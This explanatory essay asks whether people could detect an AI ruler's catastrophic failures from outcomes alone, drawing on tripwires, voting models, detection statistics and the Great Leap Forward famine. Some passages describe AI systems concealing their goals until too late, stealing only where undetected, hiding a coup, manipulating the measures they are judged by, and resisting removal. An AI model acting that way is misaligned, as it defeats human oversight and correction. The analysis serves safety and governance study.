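# Which catastrophic failures of a governing AI people could recognise by its results alone

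## What it means to judge an AI ruler by its results

An AI ruler is an AI system, or a group of AI systems, that in practice makes a society's most important decisions, whether or not humans formally approve them. People judge human governments partly by their reasons, which ministers explain and opponents, courts and newspapers challenge. An AI ruler might reason in ways that nobody under it could follow, and people could then judge it only by its results. They would still know who around them had died, what food cost, whether they could travel, and what the ruler had promised. Could they recognise a catastrophe from this alone, while they could still stop it?

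Under government by AI, AI systems make the decisions and humans live under them. The phrase "AI governance" usually refers to the laws, standards and company policies with which humans regulate AI. A country could have both, for example by regulating its AI industry strictly while letting an AI system run its economy, or it could have neither.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Handoff is the transfer of important decisions from humans to AI systems, and handback is the return of those decisions. Forecasters who write about handoff distinguish between handing off trust and handing off decisions. People hand off trust when they let AI systems get into a position to do them serious harm, so their safety depends on the systems not betraying them. People hand off decisions when they let AI systems settle what happens, either openly or through a human who signs whatever the systems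 recommend. For example, a town that lets an AI operate its dam has handed off trust, even if the council still sets the water level every morning. If the council keeps the controls to itself but adopts every level the AI proposes, it has handed off the decision.

The difference matters because a trustworthy system can still be a bad ruler. It may never lie and may step aside when told to, yet have slightly different goals from the people it governs or take risks they would refuse. If people notice the damage, they can take the decisions back from such a ruler. Once they have handed off trust as well, they can take the decisions back only if the ruler lets them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, treats this as a paradox, since a highly capable AI that accepts correction is accepting limits it could overcome.

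Critics find trust handoff hard to define. A company's employees could wreck it if they all acted together, but nobody thinks the shareholders have surrendered to them, because the employees have strong incentives not to do so. A society might likewise depend on many AI systems that check one another without being at the mercy of any one of them. This is a fair objection to treating handoff as a single event with a date. It is a weaker objection to the distinction itself, since people's power to act against an AI ruler can shrink gradually.

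People could also end up with an AI ruler without voting for one, and without anyone ever deciding to hand over power. Rost traces three routes by which an AI authority with a narrow mandate could acquire a wide one. Legislatures that like its work in one field could lawfully give it another. It could act beyond its mandate in a pandemic or a financial collapse, succeed, and get approval afterwards. And because the borders between fields are vague, an authority over energy, for example, would have grounds to move into transport and housing. Each step can be defended, usually by arguing that the AI does the job better.

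### Hidden reasoning and reasoning that no human could follow

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but required warnings about its secrecy and limitations. The developer claimed the method as a trade secret, so outsiders could not inspect it. Rost uses the case to illustrate opacity, which is reasoning that people cannot see. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, so disclosing the method would be enough for people to understand it fully. More complex systems would need better interpretability tools, which are methods for reading what goes on inside an AI.

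Incomprehensibility is a different problem, in which people have full access to the reasoning but cannot follow it because the steps exceed what human minds can do. Rost contrasts this with a judge's 200-page opinion, which few people will read but a diligent reader could follow, because judge and reader think in broadly the same way.

Rost expects incomprehensibility to be the normal case for a superintelligent ruler. If it governs better than humans because it thinks in ways they cannot, forcing it to reason in human terms would remove that advantage. This argument assumes that the advantage comes from a different kind of thinking. If the ruler merely read more and worked faster, a person might be able to follow its reasoning, given enough years. Rost concedes that it is debatable whether the obstacle is incomprehensibility or opacity, and that opacity would be an engineering problem.

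Whether an AI ruler's reasoning is hidden or incomprehensible makes little difference at first to the people living under it. They can hope to uncover hidden reasoning later, although the Loomis court could not compel disclosure even of a simple formula. If the reasoning is incomprehensible, they will never have much besides results to judge the ruler by.

Besides losing the explanations, people would have weaker checks on an AI ruler. Legislators can tolerate a central bank whose thinking is obscure because they can watch inflation, question the bank's leaders and replace them. Rost argues that such checks back each other up only while the overseers can assess performance for themselves. When the overseers are far enough behind the ruler in ability, the checks weaken together because they all depend on that assessment. Whether ordinary people can still assess any of the ruler's performance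 depends on what they can observe without help.

### Degrees of unaided observation

Unaided observation is what people learn from their own senses, their lives and talking with others, without instruments, statistical analysis or help from an AI. It comes in widely different degrees. Suppose that one person in a hundred dies in an ordinary year, and that this rate doubles under an AI ruler. The ordinary rate is the baseline, which means the normal level of deaths, hardship or restriction against which people notice a change.

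If the death rate doubled, someone who knows 150 people and relies on personal experience would lose about three of them in a year instead of the usual one or two. Three or more deaths would also occur by chance in roughly one ordinary year out of five, so this person would have very little evidence that the rate had changed.

Neighbours who compare their losses can judge better, because their combined testimony covers much more than one person's experience. But that testimony is imprecise. They may count the same death twice, they remember shocking deaths better than quiet ones, and they can share only what they dare to say aloud.

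If a clerk in a town of 5,000 recorded every burial, the register would show about 100 entries in a year when deaths doubled, up from about 50 in earlier years. Chance almost never produces a jump that large. Even a simple record kept by humans is a slight aid, because it replaces memory with a count, so it falls just outside unaided observation and serves here as a comparison case. If people could detect a failure with a paper register but not by talking to each other, they could make it detectable with very little effort.

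An AI can enter this chain without anyone noticing. A president who makes every decision in person, but relies on briefings written by an AI, has less control than it appears. Citizens are in the same position when an AI summarises, translates or selects their neighbours' testimony before it reaches them. Even if the AI passes the testimony on faithfully, it is no longer unaided, because the citizens can't tell on their own whether the AI did so.

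### Tripwires and the four conditions

An outcome-level tripwire is a result, named in advance, that should lead people to stop, remove or correct the ruler without first judging its reasons. Naming it in advance matters because a ruler that argues better than anyone else could explain away almost any disaster afterwards. Using a tripwire assumes that results are enough to judge by, at least for the worst failures.

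A tripwire works only if the failure is visible, traceable to the ruler, and noticed in time by people still able to act. Suppose an AI ruler controls the heating in a northern city. The residents have agreed on a tripwire. If any district goes a full day without heat in winter, engineers will take back control of the system. One January the ruler announces that it is cutting off one district's heat, and does so. The failure is visible because everyone there feels the cold within hours. They can trace it to the ruler because it announced the order and the next district is still warm. They notice in time because most people can get through a day or two in a cold flat. They can still act because the engineers have keys to the valve house and know how to open the valves by hand.

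With small changes to the story, the residents could no longer tell from the results that the ruler had failed. If the ruler lowers the temperature by a tenth of a degree each winter, nobody feels the difference from one year to the next. If a storm bursts pipes across the city on the same night, the residents are cold but cannot say whether the ruler is to blame. Rost expects this predicament to be common under a superintelligent authority, where people may see an outcome clearly but lack the analytical tools to work out its cause.

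The remaining two conditions concern timing and power. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that some AI failures become obvious only after it is too late. A capable system with the wrong goals might understand its situation and conceal those goals until it no longer needed to. People would then see the first sign of failure only once they had lost any means to respond. They can also lose those means gradually, without any concealment. If a heating system's engineers retire and nobody trains new ones, the residents discover when the heat goes off that nobody can operate the valve house.

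Coverage is the share of the total risk from an AI ruler that would set off a tripwire meeting the four conditions. Risk here combines how likely a failure is with how much harm it would do, so coverage can differ a good deal from the share of failures that people would notice:

coverage = (probability × harm, summed over the failures that meet all four conditions) ÷ (probability × harm, summed over all failures)

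Suppose a ruler could fail in only two ways. It has a 3% chance of causing a famine, which would kill a million people and which everyone would notice in time to remove the ruler. It has a 1% chance of causing a slow poisoning, which would kill nine million and which nobody would detect. The famine contributes 30,000 expected deaths and the poisoning 90,000. Judging the ruler by its results would catch the famine, which is three times as likely, but coverage, the share of expected deaths that comes from detectable failures, would be only 25%.

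High coverage alone does not make a tripwire good, because it can still produce false alarms. A false alarm happens when something sets off the tripwire even though the ruler has not failed. For example, an earthquake might cut the heating and lead the engineers to remove a ruler that was coping well. The residents could catch more failures by acting after one cold hour instead of one cold day, but they would also have more false alarms.

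Some wrongs have no observable results. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work Rost applies to AI, defines freedom as the absence of domination. Domination means being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, even if it never does. A benevolent ruler that nobody could overrule would dominate people even if it always kept their homes warm, and a tripwire that monitored the heating would not detect the domination.

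### How things stand in late 2026

No AI rules a country, but Diella, an AI in Albania, holds a minister's title. It began as a digital assistant on the government's e-Albania portal, and Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a virtual minister in September 2025. After the announcement, DW found it still greeting the portal's users with simple answers. The president's decrees that month made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, according to JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026). Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to annul those provisions, arguing that the president had invented a ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution.

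On October 8, 2026, the court rejected the request by a majority and left the decrees in force. But it also said that the use of AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, as Albanian Daily News reported in *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The judges based this limit on the principles of the rule of law and legality in a statement that Epoka e Re published in full in *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

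The deputies lost on narrower grounds. The court held that the provisions concerned one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule it could review. It also held that the deputies lacked standing to bring a dispute between branches of the state. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes from the full reasoning, which followed on November 9. The court described Diella as a platform for processing data in public procurement and found that it was legally neither an official nor a ministry. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

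The ruling settles only who holds public powers in law. A prime minister could keep full legal responsibility and still let a system make the decisions in practice, by signing whatever it recommended. That would hand over far more than using a tool to process tenders does.

The public is much more divided about AI's competence than about its authority. In 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. That is close to the 37% in its review of 2025, *How the World Lives with AI*. Almost 40% said an AI would weigh their interests more fairly than a person in a decision affecting daily life, and about 31% chose the person, according to CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media*.

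Yet only 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, and only 8.4% wanted a human to do so. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The project recruited its respondents online, 67% of them under 35, and does not present them as representative of any country.

Americans asked about particular decisions were about as reluctant. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026, weighted to match the population. Fewer than one in ten would let an AI decide unsupervised on hiring, lending, university places, parole or who gets medical treatment first, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involved at all. Among people who used AI daily, 82% said they understood the basics of how it works, but on average they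 correctly judged only 49% of a set of statements about it.

People do want AI to help them decide. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 49.7% preferred an AI that explains the issues while they make the community's decisions themselves, and 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part in a decision if an AI sent them a personalised report on how it would affect their household. They would still make the decision, but they would learn from an AI how a policy would affect their own homes, the one subject they ought to be best able to judge by unaided observation.

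## The argument that people need only recognise bad results

The case for judging an AI ruler by its results rests on what people know about their own lives. It has four premises:

1. The ruler's worst failures would produce results that anyone would call terrible.
2. People can recognise those results without understanding their cause.
3. People can connect those results to the ruler.
4. People can then remove or correct the ruler.

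If all four are true, people can protect themselves from the worst failures without understanding the ruler's reasoning. But the argument offers no way to catch a ruler who wastes half a country's wealth over several decades without causing anything that everyone would call terrible. It also leaves open whether the ruler has any right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, considers it a fallacy to infer from someone's superior knowledge that they are entitled to rule.

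All four premises have to hold for the same failure. If each held for 80% of the worst failures, independently of the others, all four would hold for only about 41% of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### Agreement about what is terrible

In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 lecture, the philosopher Karl Popper urged governments to work to remove concrete evils and to leave happiness to private effort. He thought people could agree fairly easily on the worst evils of their society, because many of them suffer from poverty, unemployment, oppression, war or disease every day, and the rest meet sufferers who can describe these evils. But nobody has lived in an ideal society, and he saw no scientific way to choose between two ideals, so people who disagree about them may end up fighting.

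If Popper was right, people who could never agree on what an AI ruler should aim for might still agree on what should end its rule. He also argued that nobody may treat the misery of one generation as a mere means to the happiness of later ones. An AI ruler could easily claim that a famine was necessary for a century of plenty, and nobody under it could check the plan. People who took Popper's advice would still treat the famine as a reason to remove the ruler. This would protect them from false promises, but they would also remove a ruler whose plan would have worked.

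The political theorist Judith Shklar based what she called the liberalism of fear on a similar idea. As Kaufmann explains in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar*, she started from the greatest evil instead of the highest good. She identified it as cruelty and the fear it inspires, an evil "which all of us know and would avoid if only we could". If she is right, societies with incompatible ideas of the good life could still write much the same list of tripwires.

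An essay in *Dissent* recounts an objection from a critic who was not defending cruelty. Most people might agree about right and wrong, the critic said, but they rank the vices very differently. Someone who sees sin as an offence against God will consider pride worse than cruelty. Suppose that an AI ruler painlessly caused a religion to die out within a generation. Believers might call this the worst thing that had ever happened, while their neighbours hardly minded. Such disagreements should matter less when the harm is enormous, because few people would tolerate the death of a tenth of a city, however they rank the vices.

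Popper's and Shklar's arguments also do not fully support the first premise. They gave reasons to think that people agree about the evils they encounter, but an AI ruler's worst failures might not all be evils that people recognise. For example, a slow poison that nobody detected would be among the worst failures, but nobody would complain about it.

### Whether people would notice

Popper's (1988) article on democracy, *The open society and its enemies revisited*, quotes the Athenian statesman Pericles, who said that only a few people may originate a policy but everyone can judge it. Popper added that people often misjudge, but that living through a government's time in power makes them at least partly qualified to judge it. The second premise requires only this modest claim. A patient who knows no pharmacology can still tell that she has felt worse since she started taking a pill.

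She would have more trouble if the pill took ten years to harm her, or if it dulled the pain while the disease progressed. Karnofsky (2023), in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, imagined how training could hide harm in a similar way. In his story, companies penalise their AI systems whenever they catch them doing something like stealing money. The incidents become rarer, and an enthusiast for faster progress cites the decline as proof of safety. But the systems have only learned to steal where nobody is likely to find out, or to wait until they can take far more.

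A reader who disagreed in the comments under Karnofsky's post expected the downsides of most uses of AI to be easy to notice. People notice when a self-driving car crashes or goes to the wrong place, and if an AI steals money from a bank, the bank will ask the police to investigate. The reader asked for an example of a common task in which AI would reliably do harm that nobody noticed for months or years.

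Karnofsky answered with the examples of programmers who cut corners, leaving faults that their company discovers much later, if ever, and officials who appear loyal to a leader while plotting a coup. He expected that as AI systems became more capable, people would almost never see a downside, even though there could still be some.

The reader accepted that an AI could easily repeat a fault its human raters had overlooked, such as a web page that displays badly on large screens, but did not accept the example of an AI hiding a coup. To hide a coup, the AI would have to understand that its overseers approved of it only because they did not know its plans, and then deliberately keep them from finding out. The reader doubted that AI systems of the time could learn to do this as a side effect of training on human ratings. Karnofsky expected the ability to come as people trained AI for more ambitious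 work, because a system that understands its own situation is more useful.

Karnofsky's view fits an AI ruler better on this point, since a system could hardly run a country without understanding who might remove it and what they knew. But the reader's examples are still good evidence for the second premise, because each involves a victim who has already lost something and has good reason to complain. An AI would find it much harder to hide an empty bank account from its owner than to hide a plan that had not yet hurt anyone.

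One commenter in the discussion also argued that some users must have realised that social media algorithms were recommending extremist content as soon as such videos appeared in their own recommendations. That is probably true, but those users could see only their own recommendations. To find out how many other people were getting the same videos, and what effect the videos had, they would have needed to ask a great many strangers or get data from the company.

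### Connecting the results to the ruler

People do not need to know how a ruler caused a disaster, but they need some reason to think that it did. Assigning responsibility can be hard even with human governments. Popper opposed proportional representation partly because it produces coalitions, whose members can say that their partners forced a decision on them. Voters then find it difficult to hold anyone accountable. An AI ruler that consisted of many systems, or acted through officials who signed its decisions, could make responsibility similarly hard to assign.

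The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a reason to think people can judge an authority they do not understand. As Rost summarises his view, an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. Parents, for example, already have reason to protect their children from measles. If a health agency's vaccination schedule helps them do so, they have reason to follow it without studying immunology, and they can judge the agency by its track record. Raz applied this only to cases where people can still evaluate the authority's performance themselves.

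Rost replies that a far more capable ruler would change the conditions under which people recognise bad results. A track record means little until people compare it with what would have happened otherwise. They can roughly do this for central banks and public health agencies, even though these bodies also change the conditions they work in. An AI ruler might change so much that nobody could work out how things would have gone without it. It could also anticipate which measures people would judge it by, and shape them. The ruler might be the only one able to tell people whether those measures still captured what they cared about.

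The difficulty of comparison is a serious problem for the third premise. Comparison was easy in the heating example because there was a warm district next door. If a ruler's policy covers every district and neighbouring country, people may have nowhere left to compare with their own. After an epidemic that killed a tenth of the population, the ruler could claim that a third would have died under anyone else. People would know that a tenth had died, but not whether to blame the ruler or thank it.

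Rost's point about measures applies more to some results than to others. A ruler could adjust a price index more easily than it could hide deaths from the families of the dead. Rost suggests limiting such an authority to areas where people can assess the outcomes, which would make the third premise more plausible by narrowing the ruler's role. People could also remove the ruler after any sufficiently bad result, without first deciding whether the ruler caused it.

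### Keeping or replacing a ruler by a cut-off

The political scientist John Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, worked out what happens when voters follow a rule like this. In a simplified version of his model, each term of office brings different conditions, which can take any value from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (perfect) with equal probability. The ruler sees the conditions and then chooses how much effort to make, also from 0 to 1. The people see only the results:

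results = effort × conditions

If the results are 0.4, the ruler may have made a full effort in poor conditions (1 × 0.4) or half the effort in good ones (0.5 × 0.8). The people cannot tell which, so they keep the ruler if the results reach a cut-off, K, and otherwise replace it.

Suppose that K is 0.3, and that the ruler dislikes effort but badly wants to stay. If conditions are 0.6, it can reach 0.3 with half an effort, and it stops there because doing more would gain it nothing. If conditions are 0.2, even full effort would produce only 0.2, so it makes no effort and loses office. For any cut-off, the ruler delivers exactly K when conditions are at least K, which happens with probability 1 − K, and otherwise delivers nothing. On average, then,

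expected results = K × (1 − K)

| Cut-off K | Chance that the ruler stays | Expected results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.09 |

Expected results are highest when the cut-off K is 0.5. A lower cut-off lets the ruler get by with less effort, and a higher one makes it give up too often. But even then, people get only half of the 0.5 they would average under a ruler that always did its best.

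Tripwires set only a minimum standard. In perfect conditions this ruler could deliver 1, but it delivers 0.5 because people ask for no more. If residents will act after a full day without heat, they can expect that a ruler trying to stay in power will prevent such days, but not that it will keep their flats comfortable.

The cut-off also works when people blame the ruler wrongly. In this version, they replace the ruler only when conditions had put K out of reach, so they are always reacting to bad luck, but the threat of replacement keeps it working in all other terms. However, at the best cut-off they replace it half the time. A cut-off for catastrophes would be much lower, so bad luck alone would trigger it less often, though voters' errors in assigning blame could still do damage.

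Ferejohn also showed that divided voters can lose all control over a ruler. Suppose that a ruler needs the support of two districts out of three, and each district will support it in return for ten truckloads of food. The ruler supplies two districts and leaves the third with nothing. The third would do better to ask for only nine, so it does, and whichever district the ruler then drops has a reason to ask for eight. The demands are stable only when all three districts ask for nothing, and the ruler then makes no effort.

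Voters can escape this if they agree to judge the ruler by the total instead of by their own shares. But without help they can best observe their own shares, and they can learn the total only by pooling what they know. A tripwire can solve part of the problem if every district agrees to act when any one of them goes without. The ruler then cannot buy off a majority, and people need only believe the district that is complaining.

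Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment on the original paper, corrected Ferejohn's conclusion that voters should use the same cut-off in every term. A tough cut-off in a later term makes office less valuable, which gives the ruler less reason to work hard now. In the example they solved in full, voters do best by becoming more lenient over time, and the ruler's chance of losing office falls from 50% in the first term towards about 32%. The simple formula above still holds if the ruler values office enough to make full effort whenever it must.

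Copying this leniency may be risky for people guarding against catastrophe. All the rulers in the model have the same abilities and preferences, so voters never have to worry that the one in office has behaved well only to gain their trust.

### Whether people could remove the ruler

Ferejohn's model relies heavily on the assumptions that the ruler wants to keep office and that people can remove it. For an AI ruler, these assumptions may conflict. Ferejohn found that people can demand more from a ruler that values office more, but outside the model, such a ruler also has a stronger motive to stop people from removing it. An AI that did not care about keeping power would be easier to remove, but the threat of removal would not make it work any harder. A tripwire could still protect people from that AI, because their main aim in a catastrophe is to stop the ruler.

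Voters in the model also lose nothing by carrying out their threat, because an identical replacement is always waiting. People who relied on an AI ruler for food and electricity might have no replacement. A ruler that knew this might reasonably doubt that they would carry out such a threat.

Popper argued that political thinkers should ask how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, instead of asking who should rule, as they had since Plato. His answer was to let a majority vote dismiss the government, even though majorities are often wrong. He noted that the Athenians could banish a leader purely as a precaution, without trying him or considering him guilty. People could likewise treat a tripwire as grounds for removing an AI ruler without first proving that it had bad intentions.

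Popper was describing states in which a dismissed government leaves. A human ruler who refuses to go still needs soldiers to follow orders and clerks to process payments, and they can stop cooperating. An AI ruler that ran the weapons and payment systems itself would not need their cooperation.

Rulers have sometimes given up great power willingly. Rost recalls Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC to deal with a military crisis. He resolved it within sixteen days and resigned at once, although a dictator could serve for six months. According to Rost, the Roman arrangement worked because the dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans, belonged to a community that expected him to return his powers, and would have suffered for refusing. An AI ruler might meet none of these conditions, so people might be unable to dismiss it even if they had the legal right.

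People might also be able to remove an AI ruler but decide not to. In Karnofsky's story, one person wants to stop building more powerful systems, and another answers that a less cautious company or another country would go ahead. A country that considered switching off its AI ruler could have the same fear about neighbours that kept theirs. The reader who argued with Karnofsky thought the risk of legal liability would make companies more careful, but added that this assumed human legal systems were still in force.

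## Mass death and visible suffering

Mass death seems to be the most reliable sign of catastrophic failure, because nearly everyone agrees that it is terrible and families know when they have lost someone. Visible suffering, meaning hunger, injury or illness that other people can see, is almost as reliable. But people notice either one mainly when it is sudden, concentrated in one place and unlike the troubles they are used to. An AI ruler could therefore cause an enormous number of deaths without alarming anyone if the deaths were gradual, scattered and of a familiar kind.

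### A legal definition of catastrophe

California's SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), applies to companies that build the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed, set the threshold for deaths and injuries at 100 people. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, about five to eight companies must publish plans for identifying and reducing these risks.

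SB 53 regulates companies and looks ahead to possible harm, so it is not a tripwire. A society under an AI ruler could turn its definition into one by agreeing to suspend the ruler once an incident had killed more than 50 people. The law counts only harm from a single incident, so an error by the ruler that blew up a chemical plant and killed 60 workers would trigger it. But if the ruler changed the rules for hospital admission and 60 more patients died every week, each in a different town, people might never see those deaths as one incident.

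A country of 100 million people in which 8 in every 1,000 die each year loses about 2,200 people on an ordinary day. Fifty more deaths in one building would lead the news, but nobody would notice fifty more spread across the whole country, because they would add only about 2% to the day's total.

### What one person could notice

How many deaths a person hears about depends on how many people they know. In *How Many People Do You Know?*, McCormick, Salganik and Zheng (2010) estimated that number from a telephone survey of 1,370 American adults. Respondents counted someone as known if the two could recognise each other by sight or name, could get in touch, and had been in contact within the past two years. They knew an estimated 611 people on average, though half knew fewer than about 470.

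Suppose that someone knows 600 people, and that 8 in every 1,000 die each year:

expected deaths = 600 × 0.008 = 4.8

standard deviation = √4.8 ≈ 2.2

The standard deviation measures how far the count typically strays from its average by chance. When deaths are independent of one another, it is the square root of the expected number. Statisticians often call a count unusual if it is at least two standard deviations above the average, which here means above 9.2. This person would therefore have to lose ten acquaintances in a year, about twice the normal number, before chance became a poor explanation. That would happen by chance about once in 40 years. Even if the death rate doubled, only about half of people with circles this size would lose ten or more.

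People can do much better by combining their counts. The smallest rise that stands out is roughly 2 ÷ √(expected deaths), so it shrinks as the expected number grows:

| People who pool their counts | Expected deaths | Standard deviation | Smallest rise that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 91% |
| 10 | 48 | 6.9 | 29% |
| 100 | 480 | 22 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 4,800 | 69 | 3% |

Researchers use the same principle to estimate the size of groups that are hard to count. In an example from Salganik, if someone knows 600 people and can name three who use illicit drugs, a rough estimate is that 0.5% of the population uses them. Researchers average these estimates over many respondents.

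The 3% in the last row is optimistic because it rests on the assumptions that no two people know the same person and that everyone hears about every death among their acquaintances. McCormick and colleagues note that respondents often do not know such facts about their acquaintances, and that they tend to recall too many members of rare groups, such as people who killed themselves. To compare this year's total with last year's, a thousand people would also need to have kept a register.

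Deaths are also rarely spread as evenly as the formula assumes. Respondents to the survey knew an average of 1.0 men in prison. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) was 8.0, because a few respondents knew many prisoners and most knew none. It would have been about 1.0 if prisoners had been scattered at random among everyone's acquaintances. If an AI ruler's policies killed mainly people of one class or region, the survivors in that group would have overwhelming evidence of the deaths, while everyone else would have almost none.

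### Scattered deaths and a destroyed town

If an AI ruler caused 40,000 additional deaths in a country of 100 million, spread evenly over the year and the population, the death rate would rise by 5%. The average person would lose 0.24 more acquaintances than usual, and nearly four people in five would lose no more than usual. A thousand people with no acquaintances in common would together record about 5,040 deaths instead of 4,800, so they could detect the change by pooling their counts, but only if they had a reason to start counting.

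If the ruler instead destroyed a town of 40,000 people in one night, the public would know without statistics. Relatives would get no answer when they called, lorry drivers would find the road closed, and people in the next town would have seen the fire. The harm would be the same size in both cases, but only the town's destruction would alert people to the failure.

Deaths spread over a longer period are harder to notice for a similar reason. If the 40,000 died over ten years, the annual rise would be 0.5%, which even a thousand careful observers would miss. A slow decline also gives people time to forget what was normal.

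Even a small number of deaths can be noticeable if the cause is unusual. Forty extra strokes across the country would go unnoticed among the thousands that happen anyway, but even a few deaths from a paralysis that no doctor had seen before would call for an explanation, because almost none would be expected.

### The Great Leap Forward famine

China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed more people than any other on record, yet most of the world did not know about it until about twenty years later. The calculations above suggest that nobody could miss a harm large enough to multiply the death rate, but this famine is a hard test of that idea.

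In the spring of 1958, Mao Zedong's government launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to overtake Britain's industrial output within fifteen years. It merged peasants into huge communes and sent millions of farm workers to mine coal and smelt iron. *Demographic Consequences of the Great Leap Forward in China's Provinces* (Peng, 1987) describes how false harvest reports helped turn a bad policy into a disaster. Officials competed to announce record crops, and at one point the provinces reported 500 million tons of grain, about 2.5 times the real figure. The government concluded that it had solved the food problem and told farmers to sow less grain, and the area under grain fell by 14% in 1959.

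The state also took a larger share of the harvest, up from roughly a quarter before the Leap to almost 40% in 1959, even though the 1959 harvest was 25 million tons smaller than the one of 1957. Peasants had little to fall back on. They had handed over their stoves, pots and food to communal kitchens, according to the journalist Yang (2012), in *The road to perdition*, and some communes ate all their grain by the end of 1958 because they believed the state would send more.

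Nobody in the worst-hit villages could have overlooked what followed. The political scientist James C. Scott recounts in the London Review of Books that people stripped the bark from trees and ate roots, insects and unripe crops. Yang found the elm outside his family's house bare and its roots dug up. The neighbours had drained the pond for molluscs that nobody had eaten before, and he heard no dogs or chickens. In some places survivors were too weak to bury the dead.

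The official death rates give an idea of how strong the evidence was. Zhao and Reimondos (2012), in *The Demography of China's 1958-61 Famine*, list them for several provinces, and Peng gives figures for Heilongjiang in the far north-east. Applied to someone with 600 acquaintances in the same province, they imply these numbers of deaths a year:

| Province | Before the Leap | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 |
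|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anhui | 5 | 7 | 10 | 41 |
| Sichuan | 7 | 15 | 28 | 32 |
| Henan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Heilongjiang | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| All China | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |

Peng estimated that officials registered only about 64% of deaths between 1958 and 1962, so the true numbers were higher. Many villagers knew far fewer than 600 people, but even someone in Anhui who knew only 100 would have lost about seven of them in 1960, instead of the usual one.

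A person in Sichuan could have noticed the rise in deaths in 1958, two years before the peak. In Henan, the death count would have given almost no warning until the year in which most of the victims died, and in Heilongjiang it would have given none. Hunger was an earlier signal than death. In 1958, a disabled veteran foresaw the hunger from what he could see in the fields, and slipped a note to Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, who was on an inspection tour. He described scattered grain and withered potato leaves, said that the young and strong had gone to the steel mills, and asked how people would survive the coming year.

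### Why the villagers' knowledge did not stop it

In April 1959, a friend told Yang Jisheng, then a schoolboy in Hubei, that Yang's father was starving. Yang hurried home with rice, but his father could no longer swallow and died three days later. Yang told Michigan Public (2012) that he had blamed himself for being away at school instead of helping to dig up food. He thought his family's tragedy was isolated. He explained that most people in his village never travelled more than 50 kilometres from it, and that the party controlled everything they read. He learned otherwise during the Cultural Revolution, when he heard that the provincial governor had said that about 300,000 people in Hubei starved to death.

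His case shows how someone can witness terrible evidence of a general failure and still not recognise it. Each family saw its own dead, but nobody could safely count the deaths across families. People who suffer alone easily blame themselves, as some Australians did when the Robodebt system wrongly billed them for welfare payments.

Other peasants, in Hunan, judged the cause rather well when they told Liu Shaoqi, China's president, that the famine was three parts natural and seven parts man-made. *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011) treats the role of the weather as unsettled. One economist found that drought and floods explained most of the harvest shortfall in 1960 and 1961, but that farming would have declined even without them. Peng points out that natural disasters damaged no larger a share of the fields in 1959 than in 1956 and 1957, when harvests were good. The peasants could not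 have known the national figures, but they had seen officials take the grain and send the workers away.

Scott also describes villagers raiding granaries, burning the homes of hated officials and rioting, while militiamen stopped and beat those who fled towards the cities. The victims could plainly see the famine, and many could trace it to the government, but they could not remove that government or reverse its policy.

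People who had some power mostly failed to use it. Peng Dehuai raised his doubts at a party conference in the summer of 1959, and Mao denounced him as a traitor. Leaders who had shared his doubts quickly conformed. Mao repeatedly told officials to be honest and complained that they were not, but they had seen that those who spoke honestly were punished. In October 1960 he received a frank report on mass starvation in one part of Henan. Within a month investigators were documenting deaths in the provinces. Most of the victims had already died by early 1961, when the government had abandoned the main policies and begun importing grain.

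An AI ruler with its own sensors might not depend on frightened officials and might correct such a mistake sooner. That would protect people from a misinformed ruler, but not from one that knew about the deaths and accepted them.

### Outsiders who looked and saw nothing

Refugees carried news of the famine to Hong Kong, and some Western newspapers reported it. China's government called these reports slander and invited sympathetic foreigners to see for themselves. It planned every step of their journeys, kept them away from ordinary people and sometimes put well-fed, well-dressed individuals on display. Several prominent visitors discounted the reports (New Statesman, 2010). François Mitterrand, later president of France, was among the Westerners who praised China as a country that had ended chronic hunger.

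Experts who never took the tour also missed the famine. *The Ripple that Drowns?* (Ó Gráda, 2007) quotes the Harvard economist Dwight Perkins, who wrote in 1969 that rationing and railways had averted a famine and that "few if any starved outright". Refugee interviews that London (1976) helped to collect had circulated among China specialists, but the mainstream press mostly ignored them.

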